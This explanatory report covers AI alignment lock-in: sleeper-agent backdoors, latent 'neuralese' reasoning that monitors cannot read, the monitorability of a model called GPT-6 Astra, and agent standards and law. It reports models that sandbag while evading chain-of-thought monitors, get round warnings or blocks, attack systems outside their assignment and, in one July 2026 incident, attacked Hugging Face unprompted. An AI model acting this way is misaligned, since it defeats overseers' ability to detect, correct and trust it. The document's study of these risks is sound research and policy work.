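Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, trained models to behave in a certain way and then trained them in the opposite direction. The models moved quickly back towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining, and then changed more slowly. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. A likely reason for it is that pretraining uses much more text than any later training.

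Changes to the pretraining text seem to last longer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text that could help someone make biological weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. But a filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt.

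Filtering removes knowledge, which is different from giving a model good goals. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to the latter by pretraining models of the same size with extra documents about AI systems. Documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score on test scenarios from 45% to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it. The effects weakened after the usual later training but did not disappear.

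This is good evidence that pretraining can help with alignment, but not that alignment has to start there. A developer might get some of the same benefit by giving a finished model more pretraining on the right documents, much as the conversion studies did for a new architecture. The test scenarios may also be a poor guide to how a more capable model would act when it had something to gain.

Some bad behaviour survives later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with hidden weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers trained it in deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often similar behaviour would arise by accident.

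These results make sense together if later training mostly changes what a model does in situations that come up during training. Refusals come up often, so a few examples can add or remove them. A habit that depends on a rare signal may never come up, in which case the trainers won't see it and can't correct it. Such hidden habits are a more serious problem than removable refusals for a developer that keeps its model's weights private, because outsiders have fewer ways to remove the refusals.

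### The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis

In *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, Amaral and Aschheim (2025) propose that models' behaviour becomes harder to change as AI advances. They compare current language models to children, who imitate others and are easy to redirect. They expect models to go through a phase, on the way to artificial general intelligence, in which their goals, preferences and refusals become stable and resist outside influence. Developers could cause this deliberately to make a model reliable, or it could happen unintentionally.

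Their experiment was much narrower. They took four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and trained them on a small set of texts to behave like a "cautious scientist". At intervals they tried to push each model towards or away from refusing requests, using a fixed set of prompts. If p is the probability that the model refuses under a given prompt, and p̄ is the average over all the prompts, their measure of stability is

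RE = 1 − 2 × (average of |p − p̄|).

The measure is confusingly named "refusal elasticity", since a high score means that the prompt has little effect on how often the model refuses. A model scores 1 if it refuses equally often whatever the prompt, and 0 if it always refuses under half of the prompts and never under the other half. A model that never refuses also scores 1, so a rising score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more cautious.

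In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score rose from about 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then drifted back towards its starting point by step 75, although training continued. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from about 17% to over 80%, but the model's internal activity hardly moved towards the scientist persona. Amaral and Aschheim think part of this rise came from the model adding more disclaimers. The smallest model's refusals peaked, collapsed and partly recovered. They took only five measurements of the largest model, using a compressed version.

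The experiment shows that a little training can quickly change how consistently a small model refuses. It provides no evidence of lock-in, because nobody tested how hard the change was to reverse. The result for Gemma even suggests that lock-in did not occur.

The paper's larger claims are predictions that Amaral and Aschheim have not tested. They expect stability to increase as models become more capable and more aware of their situation. They also predict that settled traits will survive further training, and that large models will settle into an identity without any training meant to give them one.

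One of their proposed tests would be very useful for judging the claim about alignment theory. It would measure the minimum training needed to reverse a settled refusal and how much general ability the model loses in the process. If both grew sharply from one generation of models to the next, C would be rising for behaviour. If refusals stayed as easy to remove as they were in GPT-3.5 Turbo, this part of the hypothesis would be wrong.

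### Monitoring reasoning that a model does not write down

A developer that moves reasoning out of the chain of thought has to find other ways to monitor it. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, measured how much this weakens oversight, using four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One wrote out its reasoning, one answered immediately, and two used latent reasoning, in which the model works through a short series of internal states instead of words.

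Each model answered a question twice, the second time with a hint such as a user's guess at the answer. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, it had relied on the hint. A monitor saw only the model's second response and had to judge whether the model had relied on the hint. Some of the models rarely followed hints, so the researchers first trained all of them to do so.

On maths problems, monitors that read the output did best with the model that wrote out its reasoning. When that model relied on a hint, its answer contradicted its last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, written reasoning gave monitors no advantage. A model can argue plausibly for almost any answer to these questions, so its reasoning rarely revealed that it had used the hint.

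The most reliable monitor was usually a probe, a small program trained to recognise hint-following from the model's internal activity as it answered. It worked for both written and latent reasoning. In maths, translating the latent states into words also made it possible to monitor the latent models as well as those that reason in writing. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the kind of task and the monitor's access to the model matter more than whether the reasoning is written.

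Their results for unfamiliar questions are less encouraging. They scored each monitor by how often it rated a case of hint-following as more suspicious than a case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they moved from one set of common-sense questions to another, the probe's average score fell by 0.05, to 0.76, for the model with written reasoning. It fell by 0.17, to 0.74, for one latent model and by 0.25, to 0.53, for the other. In maths, no probe's average score fell by more than 0.05.

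A probe also needs examples of the behaviour it is meant to find. Researchers can produce many examples of hint-following, but they may have none of a kind of deception that nobody has thought of yet. Someone reading a chain of thought might still notice such deception. In the same study, a language model with no special training read the written reasoning on new maths problems and scored 0.87.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tried to recover the reasoning itself. They applied two latent reasoning methods to both GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and a Llama model with one billion. In one problem, a model must work out how long someone spends on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The correct steps give 30, 40 and then 70. When they translated a model's internal states into the nearest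 words, those three numbers appeared in the right order.

Depending on the model, they found a complete correct solution in this way for 65% to 93% of the maths problems the model got right and 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. Solutions taken from other problems turned up in at most 8% of cases, so the method wasn't simply finding patterns everywhere.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that, unlike those searches, doesn't require knowing the correct solution. It starts with a guess about which calculation an internal state represents, changes a number in the question, and checks whether the state changes as the guess predicts. In the best case, it confirmed a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three checks, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. It worked much less often on wrong answers, which an overseer would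 most want to understand.

On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers removed the latent reasoning entirely. An overseer who translated that reasoning would have learned little about how the models reached their answers.

The models in both studies had learned latent reasoning from written solutions, which may be why their steps were so easy to translate. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during pretraining. Neither study tested models with recurrent depth, which repeat their layers. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more of its reasoning between one written word and the next.

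### Which changes stay cheap

These experiments suggest that adding recurrent depth to a finished model takes little compute, as does adding or removing an ordinary refusal. Removing a habit that appears only in rare situations is much harder. Developers can filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text with little compute, but if they wait until after pretraining, they have to train a new model. It is least clear how hard it would be to restore oversight. Probes take little compute to train, but no one has shown that they can replace readable reasoning when the danger is unfamiliar.

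Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, a small fraction of DeepSeek-V3's size, and nobody outside OpenAI can try such changes on GPT-6 Astra. Some results already vary with size. Reversion to pretraining behaviour and the hidden habits in *Sleeper Agents* were both stronger in larger models. For one of the two methods that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied, the share of answers with a confirmed chain of steps fell by as much as 49 percentage points between GPT-2 Small and the larger Llama model, but it hardly changed for the other method.

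Even an expensive change may only have to wait until the next model. A company can choose the text again each time it pretrains a model, so a filtering method developed too late for one model can still be used for its successor. The lock-in date L for pretraining data therefore moves later with each new model, unless the current model is already dangerous or the company builds its successors by continuing to train the old model.

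## GPT-6 Astra: a change of architecture and what it did to oversight

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and reported that Astra's chain of thought revealed much less about its behaviour than its predecessor's had. Journalists reported that OpenAI had changed the architecture in a way researchers had warned about the year before. People still disagree about whether the new architecture made the chain of thought less revealing.

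### The 2025 warning

About forty researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, issued that warning in July 2025. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety and gave two reasons why the opportunity exists. Transformers can't do some long tasks unless they write down intermediate results, much as most people can't multiply two five-digit numbers without paper. Models also tend to write out their thoughts even when they don't have to.

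A model's need to write out its reasoning protects oversight better than its habit of doing so, because a model can lose the habit without losing any ability. But the need applies only to tasks too hard for the model to do without writing, and Korbak and colleagues expected fewer such tasks as models improved.

They described several ways developers might lose this opportunity. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in good English. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself could teach a model to write what its trainers want to see. A new architecture could let a model do long reasoning internally, without having to write any of it down.

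Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents in which companies describe a model's tests and risks) and consider them when deciding for themselves what to train and release. A developer might, for example, reject a new architecture, or return to an earlier saved version of a model if monitorability fell during training. They did not want developers to promise to preserve the chain of thought in every case, because that might rule out training methods that make models safer overall.

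Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote the paper, so the company's scientific leadership was familiar with its argument well before Astra's release. Another co-author, Tomek Korbak, was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, when it was written and has since joined OpenAI.

### How a model can reason without writing

In an ordinary transformer, each calculation moves only from the first layer to the last. A leading model has perhaps 100 layers. The last layers' results can reach the first layers only if the model writes them down as a token and then reads that token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem.

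Recurrent depth opens a second route, because the model sends the output of a block of layers, a list of thousands of numbers, straight back to the start of that block. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that thoughts in this form, which a model can use but people can't read, are called "neuralese".

The main attraction of recurrent depth is savings in computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Marchenko and colleagues found no such savings in the small models they trained from scratch. A company may also like the design because rivals can't train their own models on reasoning that the model doesn't write out.

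### Opaque serial depth

To compare architectures, researchers need to know how much reasoning each one allows between readable words. Counting layers is a poor guide, because a layer in one design may do far more than a layer in another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) borrows a measure from the theory of computation. It breaks a model's calculation into simple operations with at most two inputs each, then finds the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before it.

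Their example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then sets the result to zero if it is negative, which makes two steps. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights, all at the same time, which is one step. Adding up the four results takes two steps, because the unit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Setting negative results to zero is one more step. The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way, so the total is

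(1 + 1) + (1 + 2 + 1) + (1 + 2) = 9.

The network carries out 47 operations altogether, but no chain of them is longer than nine.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain between points that people can read. Suppose the network feeds its output back into its input and runs again. If the output is a number that means nothing to people, the chain continues and the depth rises to 18. If the output is a readable word, the count restarts there, and the depth stays at 9 however often the network runs.

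More formally, if f is the function that the model computes between readable points, then

Depth(f) = min over C of (max over P in C of length(P)),

where C is any circuit that computes f, and P is any path through that circuit. Taking the minimum means that the answer doesn't depend on how engineers happened to write the program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also limit the size of the circuit, because a gigantic table of every possible question and its answer could compute almost anything in a few steps. Nobody can search through all the circuits, so in practice they calculate the depth of one, which gives an upper limit. For Google's Gemma 3 models, their upper limits range from 4,490 to 11,662. Longer texts make little difference, since doubling the length adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model.

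The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule for this at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They count a model's text as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human material, even if later training has made it hard to follow. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

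depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ T + 17),

where w is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and T is the length of the text in tokens. Redwood's method allows each operation to do more work than Google DeepMind's does, so the figures from the two methods aren't comparable.

The table applies Redwood's formula to an invented model with 60 layers, w = 4,096 and T = 131,072. In this model, each pass through a layer adds 82 to the depth.

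| Design | Layers passed through between readable words | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 60 layers | 60 | 4,920 |
| The same 60 layers, run twice | 120 | 9,840 |
| Ordinary model, 120 layers | 120 | 9,840 |
| 60 layers, with the middle 40 run eight times | 340 | 27,880 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 60,000 | 4,920,000 |

A model that runs 60 layers twice has the same depth as an ordinary model with 120 layers, so a small amount of looping differs little from existing practice. Redwood Research found no openly available chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years because developers have improved reasoning mainly by having models write more. Long latent reasoning would take a model far beyond these depths.

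Anyone who knows a planned architecture can calculate its depth before training starts, which makes the measure useful for choosing between designs. But depth doesn't reflect the effects of training, so two models of equal depth could differ greatly in how much they write and how honest that writing is.

### What OpenAI confirmed

*The Information*, a technology news site, reported on 1 September 2026 that Astra used recurrent depth. According to Kahn, OpenAI used it for part of the model. Pachocki and several colleagues complained that the report had caused undue alarm. They said OpenAI had limited the use of looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible, and Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. Even so, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a review of company disclosures up to October, states that OpenAI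 has not categorically confirmed the design. Outsiders don't know how many layers loop or how many times, so they can't calculate Astra's depth.

OpenAI was much clearer about the effect on oversight. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after the press report, acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The card's chapter on monitorability does not mention recurrent depth.

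The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. The first two rows give AISI's results and the others OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about the form of its reasoning (AISI's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Followed an instruction about the form of its reasoning (OpenAI's test, medium-length reasoning) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
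| Tried to get round a warning or block in office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard cybersecurity tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The times in the first row measure a problem's difficulty by how long a person would need to solve it. Without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the maths competition problems that would take a person about half an hour. AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would make the figure too high. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot check reasoning that the model does without writing it down.

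The instructions about form were harmless, such as using only lower-case letters. OpenAI tests them because a model that can control its chain of thought this much might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

Astra was harder to monitor even when nobody asked it to hide anything. OpenAI scored its monitors with a measure that rewards catching misbehaviour and clearing innocent cases. A monitor that read only the chain of thought scored lower with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned at length. A monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though OpenAI thinks some of this came from quirks in the tests. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions generally did worse with Astra.

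In another experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. A developer in that position could release a dangerous model in the belief that it was too weak to do harm. Sabotage was easier to detect, since it involves visible actions. A sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost all of it, although the system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to mark it as urgent.

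Astra still has to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough. While it did other work, OpenAI asked it to secretly solve maths problems that normally took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. A monitor with access to everything always noticed, so a long and complicated plan would probably still leave traces. But a task now has to be considerably harder before an overseer can count on seeing them.

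### OpenAI's case for releasing it

OpenAI's main defence is that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that monitoring is no substitute for a model that behaves well. The last three rows of the table support the first point, but some of the evidence depends on the monitoring that got worse. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, so Astra may have been flagged less often partly because its reasoning revealed less. For this to explain the whole difference, the share of misbehaviour that the monitor caught would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol (34/73 ≈ 0.47). The cybersecurity test doesn't have this problem, because testers can see whether an attack took place. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real.

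It is harder to say how Astra would behave outside a test. In the coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding the tasks in which either model voiced this suspicion made no real difference to the comparison. However, researchers find these suspicions by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less may reveal fewer of them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found even higher rates in its own tests and concluded that seeing little misbehaviour there was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

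AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises gave a less favourable picture. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Astra often discussed the limits of its assignment in its chain of thought before going beyond them. Overseers would lose this kind of evidence if its successors wrote out less of their reasoning.

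OpenAI also promised that, for future models, it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo pointed out that the company didn't define the limit. OpenAI also left itself free to replace the chain of thought with other kinds of monitoring, such as reading a model's internal activity. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept this promise until it publishes a numerical limit and a test for it.

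### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater ability. Pachocki wrote that monitoring could become more difficult "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Korbak called the decline a by-product of more intelligent models, according to Gizmodo. In the system card, OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not account for Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That control increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning to any significant extent.

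But this denial covers only Astra's control over its reasoning. It doesn't mention Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which recurrent depth would be more likely to increase. OpenAI also found that the two abilities are correlated. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. OpenAI could settle the question by training a version of Astra without loops in the same way and comparing the two models. Nobody else has the means to do this.

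Results from other companies are also inconclusive. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier ones. Argon's reasoning was still legible, and the model had no more control over it than Gemini 3.1 Pro did for reasoning of the same length. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier Mythos model. It also found unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. These results suggest that monitoring can become more difficult without a jump as large as Astra's. But each company uses its own tests, so the differences may come partly from the tests.

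### Fears of a precedent

Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, said the development might be the worst for AI safety so far if the press report was true. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, pointed to a July 2026 incident that investigators had reconstructed largely by reading the models' chains of thought. Several OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to.

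Kahn found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the example it set. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and asked him to lead work on a common technical standard. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed recurrent depth, according to a report by *The Information* that Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* cites via TechCrunch. If looping saves as much money as some studies suggest, a company that refuses to use it will have higher costs than rivals that do. Armstrong and colleagues modelled this kind of pressure.

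### Proposals for disclosure

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (Greenblatt et al., 2026) called on companies to report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including models they use only internally. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh monitorability against performance, and let outside experts review their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months.

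Redwood included internal prototypes partly because a company can abandon a design more cheaply at that stage. To protect trade secrets, a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of some open model's depth. Outsiders could check the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false statements. Adding recurrent depth to a finished model takes too little computing power for inspectors to notice easily, but the interviews and reports would help with this problem because the company's own engineers would know about the change.

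Davies and Bearman, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ask companies for five kinds of information:

- access for qualified outsiders to the full chain of thought and to relevant details of the architecture;
- a score for how easily people can follow the reasoning;
- tests of whether the written reasoning matches what the model actually did;
- the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss;
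- how much better monitors do when they can read the chain of thought.

By their count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each disclose the last item fully and the others only in part. Anthropic said in October that it would generally try to give outside evaluators architectural information that was highly relevant to a risk, but it worried about leaks.

The two proposals complement each other. Depth shows what an architecture makes possible, and a company can report it before training. The Institute's tests show what a finished model does, including changes that come from training. Neither proposal would stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. Davies and Bearman hope that disclosure would reassure each company that its rivals were also preserving readable reasoning, but they concede that OpenAI released Astra despite heavy criticism. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google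 DeepMind go further and propose that a developer should have to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't reduce monitorability.

### Whether the loss is permanent

If the press reports are right, GPT-6 Astra is evidence against early lock-in of architecture. OpenAI changed an important part of its design while keeping the general paradigm, and could presumably change that part back.

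Yet one company's decisions greatly weakened a property that many other people relied on. AISI, outside researchers and OpenAI's customers had no say in how Astra would reason. In the condition for switching, kqH > C + D, the direct cost C of restoring the old design may be modest, but D, the loss from falling behind rivals, could be much larger. The factor k is small because most of the harm from a failure of oversight would fall on others.

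The main problem for theory here was that nobody had worked out how much depth is too much. Lack of time mattered less, since the 2025 warning came fourteen months before Astra and the measure of depth came six months before. If OpenAI really did limit looping to keep the reasoning legible, the warning may even have influenced the design. There is still no accepted threshold for depth, and a theory that gave one could help companies agree on a limit while most of their models still have little or no recurrence.

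How easily developers could undo the loss also depends on which explanation is right. If the architecture is to blame, as the critics say, developers can remove the loops. If OpenAI is right, returning to an older design may not help, because any sufficiently capable model would have the same problem. OpenAI's explanation is less embarrassing for the company, but it gives more reason to expect the loss to last.

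OpenAI says it is studying whether it can reverse Astra's control over its reasoning in future training runs. If OpenAI and other companies repeatedly failed, that would suggest nobody knows how to do it. If they succeeded but companies still chose the less readable models, that would be lock-in. The clearest sign would be a developer withholding a readable model of almost the same ability, which it believed to be safer, for fear of losing customers to rivals. An earlier warning would be several companies reporting depths far above today's range.

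One leading model as capable as Astra and as easy to monitor as Sol would be strong evidence that the loss was reversible. Developers could also make the loss matter less by finding another way to see what a model intends, such as more reliable probes of its internal activity.

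## Technical standards and laws for AI

OpenAI could decide by itself how much of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning people could read, because no law or technical standard sets a minimum. Written rules cover some other choices that matter for alignment, including what AI agents need permission to do and which models need extra safety tests. If those rules are hard to revise, the people who drafted them may have fixed part of AI's design before theorists could advise them.

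### How a standard fixes a choice

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together. At first, a small group drafts it and can easily change it. Companies then build products that follow it, and programmers write software libraries and tests for it. After that, anyone who abandons the standard has to do without everything others have built for it.

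Suppose 50 AI applications need to work with 1,000 online tools. Without a standard, every pair needs its own connector, for a total of 50,000. If they share a standard, each application and each tool only has to support it once, which takes 1,050 implementations. A toolmaker who later prefers a different format must write 50 connectors or persuade 50 companies to support it. These are the increasing returns in Arthur's model, and they arise whether or not the format is good.

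Laws add the threat of a fine. They often leave technical details to standards, so following a voluntary standard can become the easiest way to obey the law.

### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common format for connecting AI applications to these tools. If a user asks an AI application to book a meeting, the application sends the calendar's server the name of the tool and the details of the meeting, and the server sends back the result.

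By December 2025, developers were downloading the Model Context Protocol's software kits 97 million times a month, according to the announcement of its change in ownership (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation controls the budget, but the existing maintainers still decide technical questions. Under the protocol's rules for contributors, the lead maintainers hold their position for life and can veto any decision, so a few people control changes to a protocol that many companies share.

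The Model Context Protocol's maintainers have changed it often. The first version had no authorization system for a server to check that a user has allowed an application to use an account. The maintainers added one in March 2025. In June they required a protection against malicious servers that try to obtain a user's access tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). They also removed a way of sending several requests together that they had added three months earlier.

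The largest revision, in July 2026, made each request carry all the information a server needs to handle it. Before that, a server often had to keep a record of each connection, so a user's later requests had to reach the same machine. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* explains that this worked well on one computer but badly across a large cloud service, and that Google led the effort to change it.

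The redesign broke some existing software. Monthly downloads had risen to nearly half a billion by then, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. There are fewer users than downloads, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly, but the protocol had clearly spread widely without becoming too hard to redesign. One reason is that every message includes its protocol version, so a server can support old and new applications at the same time. Fixing internet routing, by contrast, required networks to act together, and after 17 years engineers have only partly done it.

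The table compares the first version with the 2026 one on four matters that affect oversight.

| Matter | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Applications must get the user's consent before using any tool | Same rule, with an added authorization system |
| Identity | An application gives its name when it connects | An application should give its name with each request |
| Logging | Tools can send log messages to the application | Still possible, but due for removal |
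| Readable communication | Structured text, with some information kept outside the messages | Structured text, with lasting information passed openly in the messages |

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2024), states that the protocol can't enforce its rule on permission, and a later draft of the 2026 version repeats this. An application can therefore still let an agent delete files without asking anybody. The authorization rules do oblige applications to make several checks, so a security analysis that an individual submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, goes too far in claiming that MCP contains no binding security requirements.

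Identity is the least settled of the four. An application's name is only self-reported. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) write in *The New MCP Roadmap* that authorization is still "built around a person approving access in a browser". But agents increasingly run with no user present or pass part of a task to other agents, and the maintainers now want a standard way for servers to recognise them.

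The maintainers decided to drop logging from the Model Context Protocol because, according to their proposal, programmers already have better systems for it. The log messages mainly helped programmers find faults in tools and never fully recorded what an agent did, so overseers lose little. The same proposal drops "sampling", which let a tool request text from the user's AI model. Users had to approve every request, which made the feature hard to build, and few applications offered it. Toolmakers should now call an AI company's model directly, and the protocol doesn't require a user's approval for that. The proposal describes the removal as a security gain because a malicious tool could have used sampling to extract private data. That may be right, but dropping this unpopular feature also removes the safety rule that users must approve each request.

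Communication has become slightly easier to read because information that a server used to keep with the connection now has to travel as an ordinary part of a message, where both the model and an overseer can see it. But the format does not require the content to be understandable to people. A list of a thousand numbers is as valid as a sentence, so two agents could exchange the "neuralese" described earlier without breaking any rule. The protocol also doesn't cover a model's own reasoning.

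MCP will have two new versions a year from 2027. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027 and requires proposals to be final two and a half months before each release. A finished proposal that the maintainers accept would take between two and a half and eight and a half months to enter the standard. Removing a feature takes longer, because it stays for at least a year after the maintainers mark it for removal. The first scheduled version that could omit logging is due in September 2027. The adoption lag a is short for the text of this standard, although companies then have to update their products.

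### NIST's work on agent standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST can't compel anyone to follow its guidance, although customers and courts sometimes come to expect it. Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* was therefore premature in describing the launch as the moment when the risks of agents became a matter of legal compliance.

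NIST first asked how existing standards for identifying people and software could apply to AI agents, and received more than 600 responses. In October it published ten principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw, and people should be involved when the stakes are high. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to try. Its actions should leave a record that it can't alter.

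MCP doesn't meet all of these principles, and NIST accepts that current technology in general doesn't either. The decision to drop logging from MCP is compatible with the last principle, because a record that the agent can't alter would probably have to be kept outside the agent's software. NIST's final product will be a practical guide with worked examples.

NIST is also addressing agents that go beyond their instructions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October NIST and two other agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, such as confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST next plans to revise its general incident guidance and examine what AI systems should log. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that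 agents may fail faster than people can respond. The main American guidance is therefore still at an early stage, and a good argument could influence it.

### European standards and their delay

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding. Its strictest rules for finished products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or operate inside medical devices. These systems must record events automatically, and a person must be able to understand their output well enough to oversee and stop them.

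The Act leaves it to harmonised standards to specify how much understanding is enough and whether the record should include a model's written reasoning. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, regulators presume that companies that follow the standard comply with the parts of the law it covers. Companies may use another method, but they then have to prove that it is adequate.

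In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to draft the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline. In October 2025 they agreed to shorten their procedures, for example by letting some drafts skip the final vote, and aimed to finish by late 2026.

Duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. Companies would have had to obey the first set before the standards existed. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and an amending law moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The law came into force in July 2026, less than a week before the first duties would have begun.

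The delay gives theorists more time to influence how the law treats oversight, but it also gives companies more time to sell systems that the standards may not suit. The Act could then discourage companies from changing those systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its maker changes the design significantly (systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline). Even a significant change that made the system easier to oversee would end the exemption, so the Act would add the cost of compliance to C in the condition for switching.

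### The compute threshold

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

For a standard language model, a common estimate of training compute is

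operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. If it used all of its 671 billion parameters for every token, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. A choice of architecture can therefore decide whether the presumption applies.

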